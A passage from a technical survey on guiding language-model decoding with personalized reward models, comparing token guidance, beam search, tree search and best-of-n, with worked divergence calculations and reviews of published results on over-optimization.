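In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025) choose tokens by the log-ratio of their probabilities after and before preference training. They report that doing this without such a filter typically produces degenerate text. Suppose "the" has a probability of 60% both before and after training, while a rare symbol rises from 0.001% to 0.01%. The log-ratio is 0 for "the" and 2.3 for the symbol, so the unfiltered method chooses the symbol over "the".

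CoPe is less exposed to this problem because its $\alpha$ is only 0.1 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a token that the filter removes could have scored highest only if the base model assigned it less than 1/2,000 of the probability it assigned to the personalized model's top token. Repetition was still a concern on long texts, where Bu and colleagues applied a repetition penalty of 7 (a value of 1 means no penalty).

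### How small shifts add up

Best-of-64 moves the output by at most 3.17 nats, whether the answer has ten words or a thousand. Token guidance has no such limit, because its total divergence is the sum of the divergences at every step:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D_t\big]$$

$D_t$ is the KL divergence between the guided and unguided probabilities for the next token, given the text so far. Suppose every token is an even choice between a formal word and an informal one, and guidance raises the chance of the informal word to 60%. With $w = 1.5$, a reward difference of 0.27 points is enough to do this. Each step then adds $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.5)$, or about 0.02 nats.

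| Tokens in the answer | Total divergence (nats) | Draws for best-of-n to match it | Informal words with guidance | Informal words with best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.64 | 4 | 60% | 71% |
| 128 | 2.58 | 35 | 60% | 60% |
| 500 | 10.07 | 64,000 | 60% | 55% |

Best-of-64 has less effect on longer answers because chance variation averages out, leaving all 64 candidates with similar shares of informal words. Guidance favors informal words equally strongly at every length. A guided 500-token answer typically contains 300 informal words, and the reference model would write such an answer less than once in 100,000 attempts.

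Most tokens in real answers leave little room for choice, so real totals should be lower. If one token in five offered such a choice, 500 tokens would add up to 2 nats. A large total can also be harmless, since a reader who notices only the proportion of informal words would find all three guided answers equally informal. But a reader who enjoys two jokes may not enjoy eight, and long guided answers are more likely to be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. To keep the total divergence constant, a developer would have to reduce the weight as answers get longer, roughly halving it for an answer four times as long.

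Limiting the rewards helps less than it does for whole answers. If the rewards lie between 0 and $B$, the exact solution stays within about $wB$ nats of the reference model, according to a bound by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. The same argument, applied to each of $T$ tokens, gives a limit of $TwB$. With $w = 1.5$ and $B = 1$, the limit for 128 tokens is 192 nats instead of 1.5. (These limits apply to sampling. Greedy decoding always returns the same answer, so its divergence is large even without any reward.)

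Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on answers of up to 128 tokens, with a reward weight of 1.5. When Xu and colleagues used that weight on a benchmark with longer answers, ARGS produced gibberish, and the largest weight that avoided this was 0.4. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to inaccurate scores for partial answers. The cause isn't certain, because shifts that accumulate over a longer answer would produce the same pattern, and the two groups also used different models.

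An early mistake also affects everything after it. Suppose ARGS opens the answer about eggs with "Yep" because the user likes informal language, when the right answer depends on how the eggs were stored. The reference model's low probability for "Yep" lowers the score only at that token. After that, the reference model conditions on "Yep" and favours text that agrees with it, so the term meant to keep the answer sensible now reinforces the mistake. Best-of-n scores complete answers, so it can still reject this one if the reward model penalizes the mistake.

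If guidance caused one such mistake in every 500 tokens on average, 23% of 128-token answers and 63% of 500-token answers would contain at least one. Scoring whole steps instead of tokens gives a system fewer chances to commit too early.

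## Beam search and tree search with step-by-step scores

Beam search builds an answer in steps, which may be sentences, paragraphs or lines of reasoning. It keeps several unfinished answers, or prefixes, at once, so a single bad choice needn't decide the result. Suppose the system can hold 16 prefixes and keeps four of them after each step. One round goes like this:

1. The reference model writes four alternative next steps for each of the four prefixes, which gives 16 candidates.
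2. The process reward model scores each candidate.
3. The system keeps the four candidates with the highest scores and deletes the other twelve.
4. The next round starts from those four. When the answers are finished, the system returns the one with the highest score.

Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that two simpler methods are the extremes of this procedure. If the system keeps all 16 prefixes and writes one continuation for each, the procedure becomes best-of-16, because nothing is deleted until the end. If it keeps one prefix and writes 16 continuations, the procedure becomes greedy step selection, because the system commits to the top-scoring step every time.

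Greedy step-by-step selection and best-of-16 generate about the same amount of text, but greedy selection optimizes much harder. Picking the best of 16 candidates at each of ten steps can move the output up to 18 nats from the reference model. Best-of-16 moves it by at most 1.84 nats, and best-of-n would need about 250 million samples to reach 18. Most of greedy selection's extra optimization is against the scores of unfinished text.

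### What Monte Carlo tree search adds

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree, so it can return to a neglected branch, whereas beam search cannot recover a prefix it has deleted. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes Monte Carlo tree search as four phases that repeat until the computing budget runs out. The search walks down the tree to a promising prefix, adds new next steps to it, has the language model finish the answer from there, and uses the finished answer's score to update the average score of every prefix along the path.

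To choose a branch, the search usually adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited:

$$\bar r_j + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_j}}$$

In *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), $\bar r_j$ is the branch's average reward, $n_j$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $C$ is the strength of exploration. Suppose one branch averages 0.7 after 20 visits and another averages 0.6 after 4. With $C = 0.5$, the totals are 0.90 and 1.05, so the search tries the second branch next.

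Finishing the answer also lets the search judge each prefix by complete answers that follow from it, instead of scoring a fragment, but it means generating a lot of text that is then discarded.

### How a doomed prefix wins

Joo and Klabjan call a prefix viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. Greedy selection fails at a step if a nonviable prefix outscores every viable one, and their first theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of this.

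The theorem assumes that each score is the prefix's true value plus a bias of limited size plus random noise. The noise is normal with mean zero, has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every candidate at that step, and is independent between candidates. Let there be $N_+$ viable and $N_-$ doomed candidates. Let $\gamma$ be the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any doomed one before the noise, measured in units of $\sigma$. Then for any number $a$,

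$$P(\text{failure}) \ge \Phi(a)^{N_+}\left[1 - \Phi(a+\gamma)^{N_-}\right]$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix gets noise above $a$. The second is the chance that at least one doomed prefix gets enough noise to overcome its deficit and pass the same cutoff. Every choice of $a$ gives a valid bound, so the best one is the largest.

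With two viable prefixes, 14 doomed ones and a gap of two standard deviations, the best choice is about $a = -0.15$. The first factor is $0.44^2 \approx 0.19$ and the second is $1 - 0.968^{14} \approx 0.37$, so the search fails at least 7% of the time. Greedy selection can't recover from such a failure, so over ten steps of this kind it loses every path to the right answer with a probability of at least $1 - 0.929^{10}$, or about 52%. Longer solutions are therefore riskier even if, as Joo and Klabjan assume, the scores become more accurate towards the end.

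These figures are minimums. If every viable prefix leads every doomed one by exactly two standard deviations, the actual failure rate is 19% per step and 88% over ten steps.

A larger pool gives doomed prefixes more chances to be scored far too high, but viable prefixes can be scored too high as well. If the pool grows to 62 doomed prefixes and still only two viable ones, the minimum failure rate rises from 7% to 20%. If it grows to 56 doomed and eight viable, the same proportions as before, the rate falls from 7% to 2%. A larger pool therefore hurts mainly when the reference model rarely generates a viable step. It can also hurt if scores vary more for doomed prefixes than for viable ones, but the theorem assumes they don't.

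### What a wider beam changes

A beam that keeps $w$ prefixes drops every viable one only if at least $w$ doomed candidates outscore them all. The table applies this to the same pool of two viable and 14 doomed prefixes. The last two columns assume that every viable prefix leads by exactly two standard deviations.

| Prefixes kept | Minimum failure rate per step | Actual rate per step | Actual rate over ten steps |
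|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 14% |

A wider beam helps a lot in this model because the errors are independent. In a real beam, several candidates often continue the same prefix and share most of their text, so they probably share errors too. If four near-copies all get the same inflated score, a single scoring error fills a beam of four. Even if a viable prefix stays in the beam to the end, the system can still choose the wrong finished answer.

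### Results on mathematics problems

Cinquin and colleagues compared these methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a seven-billion-parameter language model and a process reward model from the same family.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search, four prefixes kept | 71.9% | 210 |
| Greedy selection from 20 candidates | 71.2% | 187 |
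| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

Only greedy selection was significantly worse than best-of-8. The average for Monte Carlo tree search depends heavily on one multiple-choice test, where it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-8. Without that test, Monte Carlo tree search would average 73.0% and best-of-8 would average 72.6%. The fairest reading is that both beam search and Monte Carlo tree search tied with best-of-8, although beam search generated two and a half times as much text as best-of-8 and Monte Carlo tree search generated eleven times as much. At least one of the eight sampled answers was right 79.8% of the time, so better selection could have helped every method.

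The process reward model's scores correlated at about 0.5 with the correctness of the final answer near the end of a solution, but at only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were therefore least reliable for early prefixes, although Cinquin and colleagues, who counted steps back from the end, describe this as a loss of reliability with depth. The weaker early correlation explains why early pruning is risky, but it doesn't show that best-of-n's advantage grows with solution length.

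Evidence that pruning itself does damage comes from Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They counted a problem as solved if any finished answer was right, which removes the final choice from the comparison. On grade-school problems, beam search with a process reward model beat ordinary sampling by more than 20 points when each produced one answer. It had fallen behind by 16 answers and trailed by about five points at 32. On competition problems, the deficit at 32 answers was nearly 30 points. (At small sizes, search helped most on problems of moderate difficulty, a pattern that Snell and colleagues had reported in 2024.)

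Yu and colleagues also examined failed searches that used a related scorer, trained to predict whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the scorer at some step rejected every path that could still succeed. In the rest, the language model failed to write a viable step.

### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, changes only the pruning rule. Ordinary beam search keeps the prefixes with the highest scores. Maximin search chooses a set $S$ of the same size that maximizes

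$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} K_{ij}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of prefix $i$, and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between prefixes $i$ and $j$, computed from the process reward model's internal representations. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and each prefix has a similarity of 1 with itself. $B$ scales the penalty, which is $4B$ for four identical prefixes and $2B$ for four unrelated ones.

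The penalty makes sense if errors are correlated, because a scorer that overrates one prefix probably overrates its near-copies too. Joo and Klabjan assume that the error changes smoothly between similar prefixes and that $B$ limits its overall size. They prove that the penalty then equals the largest total error the chosen set could have, so the rule picks the set whose total true value is highest in the worst case.

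For example, suppose the system must keep two of three prefixes, with $B = 1$. The first two score 3.0 and 2.9 and have a similarity of 0.9. The third scores 2.5 and has a similarity of 0.1 with each of the others. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two. Under the maximin rule, that pair is worth $5.9 - \sqrt{3.8} = 3.95$, while the first and third are worth $5.5 - \sqrt{2.2} = 4.02$, so the rule keeps the third prefix instead of the second. If the third scored 2.4, both rules would delete it, because the penalty changes which prefixes are kept only when their scores are close.

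Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search improves on ordinary guided search by 17% to 35% on average. They tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model and a limit of 16 or 64 answers. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition problems) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition.

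Their published accuracies imply smaller gains. For Qwen, the average relative improvement was 28% with 16 answers and 3% with 64. For Phi, it was 26% and 9%. The two large figures come mostly from AIME, which has only 30 problems per edition. In one case, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, or from fewer than three problems solved to five. The average gain was 2.75 percentage points on MATH-500 and one point on GSM8K. Still, maximin search matched or beat best-of-n in all 16 comparisons, while ordinary guided search did worse than best-of-n in nine. Maximin search also added only about 0.3% to the running time.

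Another test, on 100 problems, added random noise to the scores. At a moderate noise level, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. But the noise was independent between scores, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty works for the proposed reason, which is that similar prefixes share errors.

### From correct answers to a user's taste

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem but not whether a response suits a user's taste, so applying these results to personalized reward models requires extrapolating from the experiments.

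The selection argument carries over most directly because it requires only that the scores contain errors and that the search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes. A search that prunes ten times selects for errors in the prefix scores ten times, whether those scores are meant to predict whether a proof is correct or whether the user will like an email.

The 52% figure does not apply to tasks like writing emails. A prefix in a proof can make the right answer unreachable, but few opening sentences make a good email impossible. A stiff opening makes the email worse for the user, and later sentences can partly make up for it. Mistakes would still accumulate over a long answer, but quality would decline gradually.

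Maximin search only partly applies to personalized reward models. Similar drafts probably share errors about a user's taste, so its penalty should keep the drafts more varied. But a more varied beam can't correct a mistaken user vector, because the system uses the same vector to choose among the finished drafts.

Better search can make reward hacking worse because a prefix score can be wrong in two ways. It can be a poor estimate of the finished answer's score, or it can be a good estimate of a score that doesn't reflect what the user wants. Finishing answers before scoring them, as Monte Carlo tree search does, reduces only the first kind of error.

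*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in prefix scores add up over a long answer, and proposes a backtracking method to correct for them. Suppose a scorer overrates any prefix ending in one of two equally good words by 10%. Guided sampling then picks that word 52.4% of the time, which is a noticeable excess over 1,000 such choices. The backtracking method moves randomly through the tree, sometimes adding a step and sometimes erasing one. In the long run, it produces finished answers in the proportions set by their final scores, even when the prefix scores are imperfect. If those final scores come from a faulty personalized reward model, the method reproduces the faults more faithfully than guided sampling does.

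### Tree search with preference rewards

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is one of several methods that guide tree search with rewards learned from preferences. The search starts with 128 partial answers, keeps the best quarter, and writes four continuations of each. It does this over four layers and generates as much text as best-of-128. Qiu and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model's scores for partial answers had little correlation with its scores for the finished ones. They therefore score partial answers by how much preference training raised the probability of each token, giving early tokens more weight. They use a reward model to choose the final answer.

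GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answers to those of best-of-128 about 60% to 65% of the time, on 100 prompts from each of four datasets. With only eight openings, TreeBoN still won 55% of comparisons while using about 6% of the computation. Its win rate kept rising up to 128 openings, showing no sign of overoptimization in that range.

GPT-4 is a partly independent judge because it didn't guide the search. However, it may share biases with the reward model, such as the preference for padded text that the related model GPT-4o showed on PreferenceHack. Qiu and colleagues did not ask people to rate the answers.

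Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, train a process reward model on shortened versions of preference pairs, as PARGS does. But they drop a shortened pair if a reference reward model disagrees with the original label, and they give more weight to pairs on which the reference model is confident. They measure the average reward and how often GPT-4 judges an answer at least as good as one from ordinary decoding. The table gives their results on dialogue with an eight-billion-parameter language model.

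| Scorer | Search | Average reward | GPT-4 win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | Beam search over chunks of text | 3.67 | 66.0% |
| Original reward model | Best-of-64 | 3.50 | 70.3% |
| New process reward model | Beam search over chunks of text | 3.73 | 70.3% |
| New process reward model | Best-of-64 | 3.24 | 75.0% |

With both scorers, beam search achieved a higher average reward than best-of-64 but did worse in GPT-4's evaluation. This is consistent with reward hacking, although gaps of four or five points could be due to chance. The new scorer improved both search methods' results in that evaluation, although the average reward fell with best-of-64.

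*COS(M+O)S* (Materzok, 2025) used Monte Carlo tree search to plan short stories, guided by a small classifier that estimates whether a plot is good, and asked people to compare the plots. In small tests, 67% to 77% of participants preferred the plots that the classifier rated highest to ones it rated lower. This suggests that the classifier could still rank plots after the search had optimized for its score. But the participants compared plots from within the search, so the tests don't show whether more search would have made the stories better or worse.

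One of the classifier's features may have helped. It scores moderately surprising text highest, so the search can't keep raising that score by making a plot stranger.

None of these three systems used a scorer fitted to an individual user. *PrefReward* (2026) uses a personalized score, which compares each candidate with the average profile of the user's past preferences, but it chooses among complete answers with best-of-n. No one seems to have tested whether tree search would exploit the errors of one user's reward model faster than best-of-n does.

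## What happened when personalized reward models steered generation

Rezk and colleagues guided generation with several personalized reward models, including LoRE, PReF and VPL, using ARGS as the search method. They then compared the output with what each user had written for the same task. The reward models usually scored the guided text higher than unguided text, but the guided text was little or no closer to the users' own writing.

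### Three datasets and three measurements

The reward models had at most half a billion parameters, and each method adapted to users who were absent from its training data.

| Dataset | Texts | New users | Comparisons per new user | Largest reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | Summaries of Reddit posts | 31 | 100 | 1.7 billion parameters |
| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 139 | 14.5 | 7 billion parameters |
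| Pref-LaMP | Titles of research papers | 126 | 49.2 | 7 billion parameters |

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP for this study. Each prompt is a paper's abstract. The preferred answer is the title its author gave it, and the rejected answer is the title of a similar paper by someone else. They first had a language model write the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could spot those without learning anything about preferences.

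Using human titles solves that problem, but the rejected title then belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often rank it lower just because it doesn't fit the abstract. A reward model shared by all users ranked 85% of the pairs correctly, which suggests that personal taste matters little in these comparisons.

Two of the three measurements count how often a scoring function $f$ puts the preferred answer first in a user's $m$ held-out comparisons:

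$$\text{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_k, y_k^{+}) > f(x_k, y_k^{-})\big]$$

In ranking accuracy, $f$ is the reward model, while in policy accuracy it is the score that guides decoding, which combines the reference model's log-probabilities with the reward. A reward model can rank answers well and still have low policy accuracy if the reference model gives worse answers enough extra probability to outweigh the reward.

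The first two measurements use existing answers. For the third, the system writes a title for each abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words the new title shares with the author's. This test is possible only with Pref-LaMP.

### From ranking accuracy to policy accuracy

On TLDR and PRISM, methods with higher ranking accuracy were only somewhat more likely to have higher policy accuracy. Rezk and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that are in the same order on both measures minus the share in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, which means that the method with better ranking accuracy also had better policy accuracy in about 54% to 65% of pairs.

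Each of these correlations covers only eight methods. If the methods were ranked at random, tau would be at least as far from zero as 0.31 more than a quarter of the time, so the results can't distinguish a weak relationship from none.

On TLDR, LoRE had a policy accuracy of 81% with the 1.7-billion-parameter reference model, compared with 65% for the reference model's log-probabilities alone. Every other method did worse than the reference model alone, so adding their rewards made the combined score worse at identifying the preferred summary.

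The PRISM results are less certain. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 139 pairs, one per new user, which would give each figure a sampling error of about four points. Rezk and colleagues emphasize that VPL had the highest policy accuracy on PRISM, although its ranking accuracy was 9.5 points below the shared model's. But with the two larger reference models, the shared model had slightly higher policy accuracy too.

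### High scores and similar titles

On Pref-LaMP, each reward model also evaluated its own results by comparing guided titles with unguided ones. The table gives the results for the seven-billion-parameter reference model. Vanilla RM, Vanilla RM-v2 and GenARM are baselines without user-specific parameters. Vanilla RM takes its reward from the last token, while Vanilla RM-v2 averages a reward over all tokens. MPU-Avg uses a small network for each user, and LoRE-Alt alternates between training LoRE's base rewards and its user weights.

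| Method | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy | Wins by its own score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | 45.5 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
| LoRE-Alt | 85.0% | 66.5% | 96.3% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3% | 64.0% | 69.9% | 45.9 |
| Vanilla RM | 85.0% | 69.1% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| Vanilla RM-v2 | 84.7% | 78.4% | 84.4% | 38.9 |
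| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.9 |

GenARM improved 99.8% of titles by its own score, but its ROUGE-1 was slightly lower than without guidance. Across the four sizes of reference model, none of the other measurements predicted ROUGE-1. Kendall's tau with ROUGE-1 was between −0.11 and −0.15 for ranking accuracy, between −0.02 and −0.16 for policy accuracy, and between −0.03 and −0.19 for self-judged wins.

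### Was the guidance harmful or just ineffective?

Rezk and colleagues interpret the high win rates as reward hacking, which requires a fall in true reward, but ROUGE-1 hardly moved for most of these methods. GenARM's ROUGE-1 was 0.3 points lower than with no guidance, which is less than the variation between its runs (0.5 points), and its BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, was slightly higher. Its win rate shows that a reward model's scores are unreliable for text it helped to choose, but doesn't show that the text got worse.

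Several methods probably barely changed the wording of the generated text. LoRE, MPU-Avg and Vanilla RM had ranking accuracies from 66% to 85%, yet their ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.05 points of each other at every size of reference model. PReF ranked pairs no better than chance and still scored 0.4 points above generation without guidance. The small gain that these methods share may therefore come from a difference in decoding settings rather than from anything the reward models learned.

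Vanilla RM scored its guided title above the unguided one 99.9% of the time, which doesn't fit this explanation so easily, because the two can rarely have been identical. A small change repeated in almost every title, perhaps in punctuation, would explain both results, because ROUGE ignores punctuation and a reward model may not. Counting the words the guidance changed would settle the question.

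If most methods had no real effect, the correlations with ROUGE-1 are also less informative than they look. Kendall's tau weights a 0.05-point difference between two methods the same as a seven-point difference. When most of the differences are noise, we would expect a correlation near zero, and it does not show whether a more accurate reward model would help under guidance strong enough to change the text.

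Vanilla RM-v2 reduced ROUGE-1 by 6.5 to 11 points, depending on the reference model, while its own win rate stayed between 84% and 98%. It also had the highest policy accuracy of any reward-guided method at every size. This looks like reward hacking, although BERTScore fell by at most about two points, so the titles may have kept their meaning and changed mainly in wording or length. Vanilla RM-v2 had no user-specific parameters, so personalization did not cause the clearest harm in the study.

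The low averages for VPL and LoRE-Alt seem to come from occasional runs that scored very poorly. VPL's ROUGE-1 had a standard deviation of 14 points across runs. If each average covers three runs, VPL's figures are consistent with two runs at about 46, close to most other methods, and one at about 21. The same calculation for LoRE-Alt gives two runs at 46 and one at 31. A developer who trained a model once with either method could therefore get ordinary results or very bad ones.

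Rezk and colleagues did not report results for different guidance weights, so it is hard to compare the methods fairly. Because reward models differ in the size of their scores, the same weight may have too little effect with LoRE and too much with Vanilla RM-v2. A higher weight for LoRE might have made its titles better or worse.

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang and colleagues ran such a sweep with general reward models for controlled decoding, a related token-level method. Performance dropped quickly with one reward model, even at low strengths, and barely improved at any strength with another. They conclude that the decoding method itself caused the poor results in that setting, so a better weight may not have helped ARGS either.

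The task also limits what the results can show. A title is short and largely determined by the abstract, so it leaves less room for a user's taste in tone or detail than an email or an essay would. ROUGE-1 compares the generated title only with the one the author published, so an equally good alternative that the author considered may score badly.

### Examples in the prompt

The advantage of retrieved examples depended on the size of the reference model. At seven billion parameters, even randomly chosen examples raised ROUGE-1 from 45.5 to 47.4. At half a billion parameters, random examples lowered it from 40.3 to 38.2 and retrieved examples lowered it to 40.0, while LoRE reached 41.4. Small models may be unable to use the examples well.

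This comparison supports putting examples in the prompt more strongly than it counts against reward models. The prompt includes actual titles, and a language model can copy their format and vocabulary, which raises ROUGE scores, whereas a reward model compresses the same comparisons into a score. A system can also combine the two approaches by putting examples in the prompt and then using a reward model to choose among the resulting answers.

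### Choosing among whole answers

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, tested this combination with 1 to 30 candidates. Their four-billion-parameter language model was given retrieved examples of the user's writing and, in some tests, a description of the user's style. The reward models had 1.5 billion parameters, with a separate adapter for each user. Zhang and He trained them to predict each candidate's ROUGE score against the user's own text, then used ROUGE to judge the selected answers on new prompts.

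The table gives average ROUGE scores for best-of-30 when the prompt included both examples and a style description. The "weighted" reward model also learns how unpredictable each training score is and gives unpredictable ones less weight.

| Task | Random pick | Shared reward model | Ordinary per-user model | Weighted per-user model | Highest ROUGE in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.376 | 0.316 | 0.460 | 0.531 | 0.594 |
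| Paper titles | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.600 | 0.647 | 0.689 |
| Abstracts | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.418 | 0.441 | 0.456 |
| Posts on a topic | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0.262 | 0.286 | 0.303 |
| Product reviews | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0.352 |

Choosing headlines with the shared model gave clearly worse results than picking at random. Both kinds of per-user model helped on every task, and the weighted model achieved 60% to 84% of the possible gain. Its scores kept rising as the number of candidates increased to 30, with no sign of overoptimization.

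To explain the differences, Zhang and He estimate what fraction of a perfect selector's gain a reward model should achieve:

$$(1-\alpha)\big[(1-\beta)\,\bar\rho_{+} - \beta\,|\bar\rho_{-}|\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of users for whom the scores have almost no correlation with quality. $\beta$ is the share of the other users' prompts where higher-scoring candidates tend to be worse. $\bar\rho_{-}$ is the average correlation between score and quality on those prompts, and $\bar\rho_{+}$ is the average on the rest of these users' prompts. For headlines without the style description, the ordinary per-user model had $\alpha = 0.20$, $\beta = 0.33$, $\bar\rho_{+} = 0.273$ and $\bar\rho_{-} = -0.202$, which gives 0.09. The weighted model's figure was 0.47.

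Zhang and He classify a negative correlation on a prompt as reward hacking. Some of these cases must be due to chance, because random scores would produce a negative correlation on about half of all prompts. Their formula also can't describe overoptimization, because its curve can only rise or only fall as candidates are added.

High overall agreement with ROUGE did not guarantee good selection. The ordinary headline model's scores correlated at 0.79 with ROUGE overall, but best-of-30 improved ROUGE by only 8% over a random pick. A scorer can reach a high overall correlation by giving higher scores to outputs for easy prompts, but best-of-n needs it to distinguish candidates for the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is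 random and averages 0.74, however well the judge's scores separate easy prompts from hard ones.

These reward models also had far more data than a new user could provide. Zhang and He chose the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task and trained on 80% of each user's data. When they halved the headline training data, the weighted model's ROUGE score rose from 0.138 with five candidates to 0.145 with 15, then fell to 0.141 with 30. With a tenth of the data, it fell from 0.134 with five candidates to 0.130 with 30, barely above the 0.128 from a random pick. These declines are no larger than the variation between runs, but they would be expected if scarce data makes overoptimization start sooner.

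ROUGE was both the training target and the evaluation metric, so a reward model that exploited ROUGE's flaws would look successful. Zhang and He therefore also scored headlines chosen from 30 candidates with a second measure, the similarity between numerical representations of two texts' meanings. The weighted model scored 0.392, compared with 0.372 for a random pick. The ordinary per-user model, which had raised ROUGE, scored 0.362, worse than the random pick. If the second measure is closer to what users value, the ordinary model's result is a mild case of reward hacking.

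Two other studies also judged best-of-n by overlap with the user's own text. Ma and colleagues, whose small scorer has no user-specific parameters, found that its choices improved with more candidates on all nine datasets, although the gain levelled off at 16 to 32 candidates on four. When one general reward model chose the answers, ROUGE-L on paper titles fell by 0.038 between 1 and 64 candidates. Ma and colleagues also tried steering a single answer as the language model wrote it, which on seven datasets did better than a single unguided draw but worse than choosing among four finished answers. Some of the weak results for ARGS may therefore come from steering unfinished text rather than from poor reward models.

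The profiles in *PrefReward* are a language model's ratings on 41 style labels, such as "formal" and "vivid", and the system chooses among ten candidates. For product reviews written by an off-the-shelf language model, ROUGE-1 rose only from 0.314 to 0.316. With a model trained on the task, it reached 0.339, compared with 0.328 for the best retrieval method and 0.260 without personalization. The comparison with retrieval seems fairer, because drawing ten candidates is unlikely by itself to explain the large gain over no personalization. But the study did not vary the number of candidates or test picking one at random.

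### Does ranking accuracy predict best-of-n results?

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging link between ranking accuracy and results. The benchmark contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the user asking it wanted covered. In every pair of answers, one addresses these points and the other avoids them, although human annotators rated both highly for general quality. Of the models tested without the user's history, the best ranked about 75% of pairs correctly.

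In a test of whether this accuracy predicts performance, six general reward models each chose among 16 answers from a half-billion-parameter language model. A 32-billion-parameter model with access to the user's list judged the selected answers. The selections of all six reward models scored between 0.18 and 0.23, compared with an average of about 0.14 for a single draw. The most accurate reward model also gave the best result.

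Over all six models, however, the rank correlation between accuracy and best-of-16 performance was only 0.26. Ranking six models at random would give a correlation at least that high about a third of the time. The correlation for two earlier personalized benchmarks was lower, at 0.09, but six models are too few to establish a difference. The correlation would be 0.70 without one model, which was the least accurate but came second in best-of-16.

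None of the six reward models received any information about the user, so the improvement came from general quality or from points that many users would want. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs contrast an answer that covers the user's points with one that deliberately avoids them, and sixteen answers from the same small model would differ much less. When Ma, Gao and colleagues used the same reward models for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, two of the six made the language model's answers worse, which never happened with best-of-16.

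### Who judged the answers

Scoring answers with more rubrics raised P-GenRM's accuracy on a personalized set of chatbot comparisons from 72.7% to 75.9%, about the same gain as on PRISM. Accuracy here measures agreement with real users' recorded choices. But those users chose between existing answers, so the gain doesn't show that the reward model would avoid overrating answers found by searching for high scores.

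Zhang and colleagues also used P-GenRM to train an eight-billion-parameter language model, and three language models rated the results. The average rating rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, above the 3.16 of a 70-billion-parameter model without this training. This suggests that the reward model can improve text as well as rank it, provided the ratings reflect what a particular user likes.

Strong general-purpose models may not be reliable judges of what a particular user prefers. Zhang and He gave one such model examples of a user's headlines and asked it to rate 30 candidates. It ranked the user's actual headline 12.7th on average, compared with about 15th for random ratings. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that human ratings of personalized answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with ratings from trained reward models and from the stronger language-model judges.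 Trained human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, so other people's ratings can't fully replace the user's own.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' study, volunteers judged answers personalized for them, but the search strength was fixed. Zhang and He varied the number of candidates, $n$, with per-user reward models, but judged the full curves by the same measure that they had trained the models to predict. No published study seems to have varied $n$ with reward models fitted to individual users and had those users, or another independent judge, rate the answers at each value of $n$.

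## Keeping the output close to the reference model

A developer who doesn't know how much to trust a user's reward model can limit how far the search moves the output from the reference model's ordinary answers. Those answers are usually sensible, and reward models tend to be most accurate on answers like them, so staying close should avoid the worst errors. How well this works depends on how closeness is measured and how ordinary the user's tastes are.

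### The penalized objective

As before, the usual objective is expected proxy reward minus a penalty on divergence:

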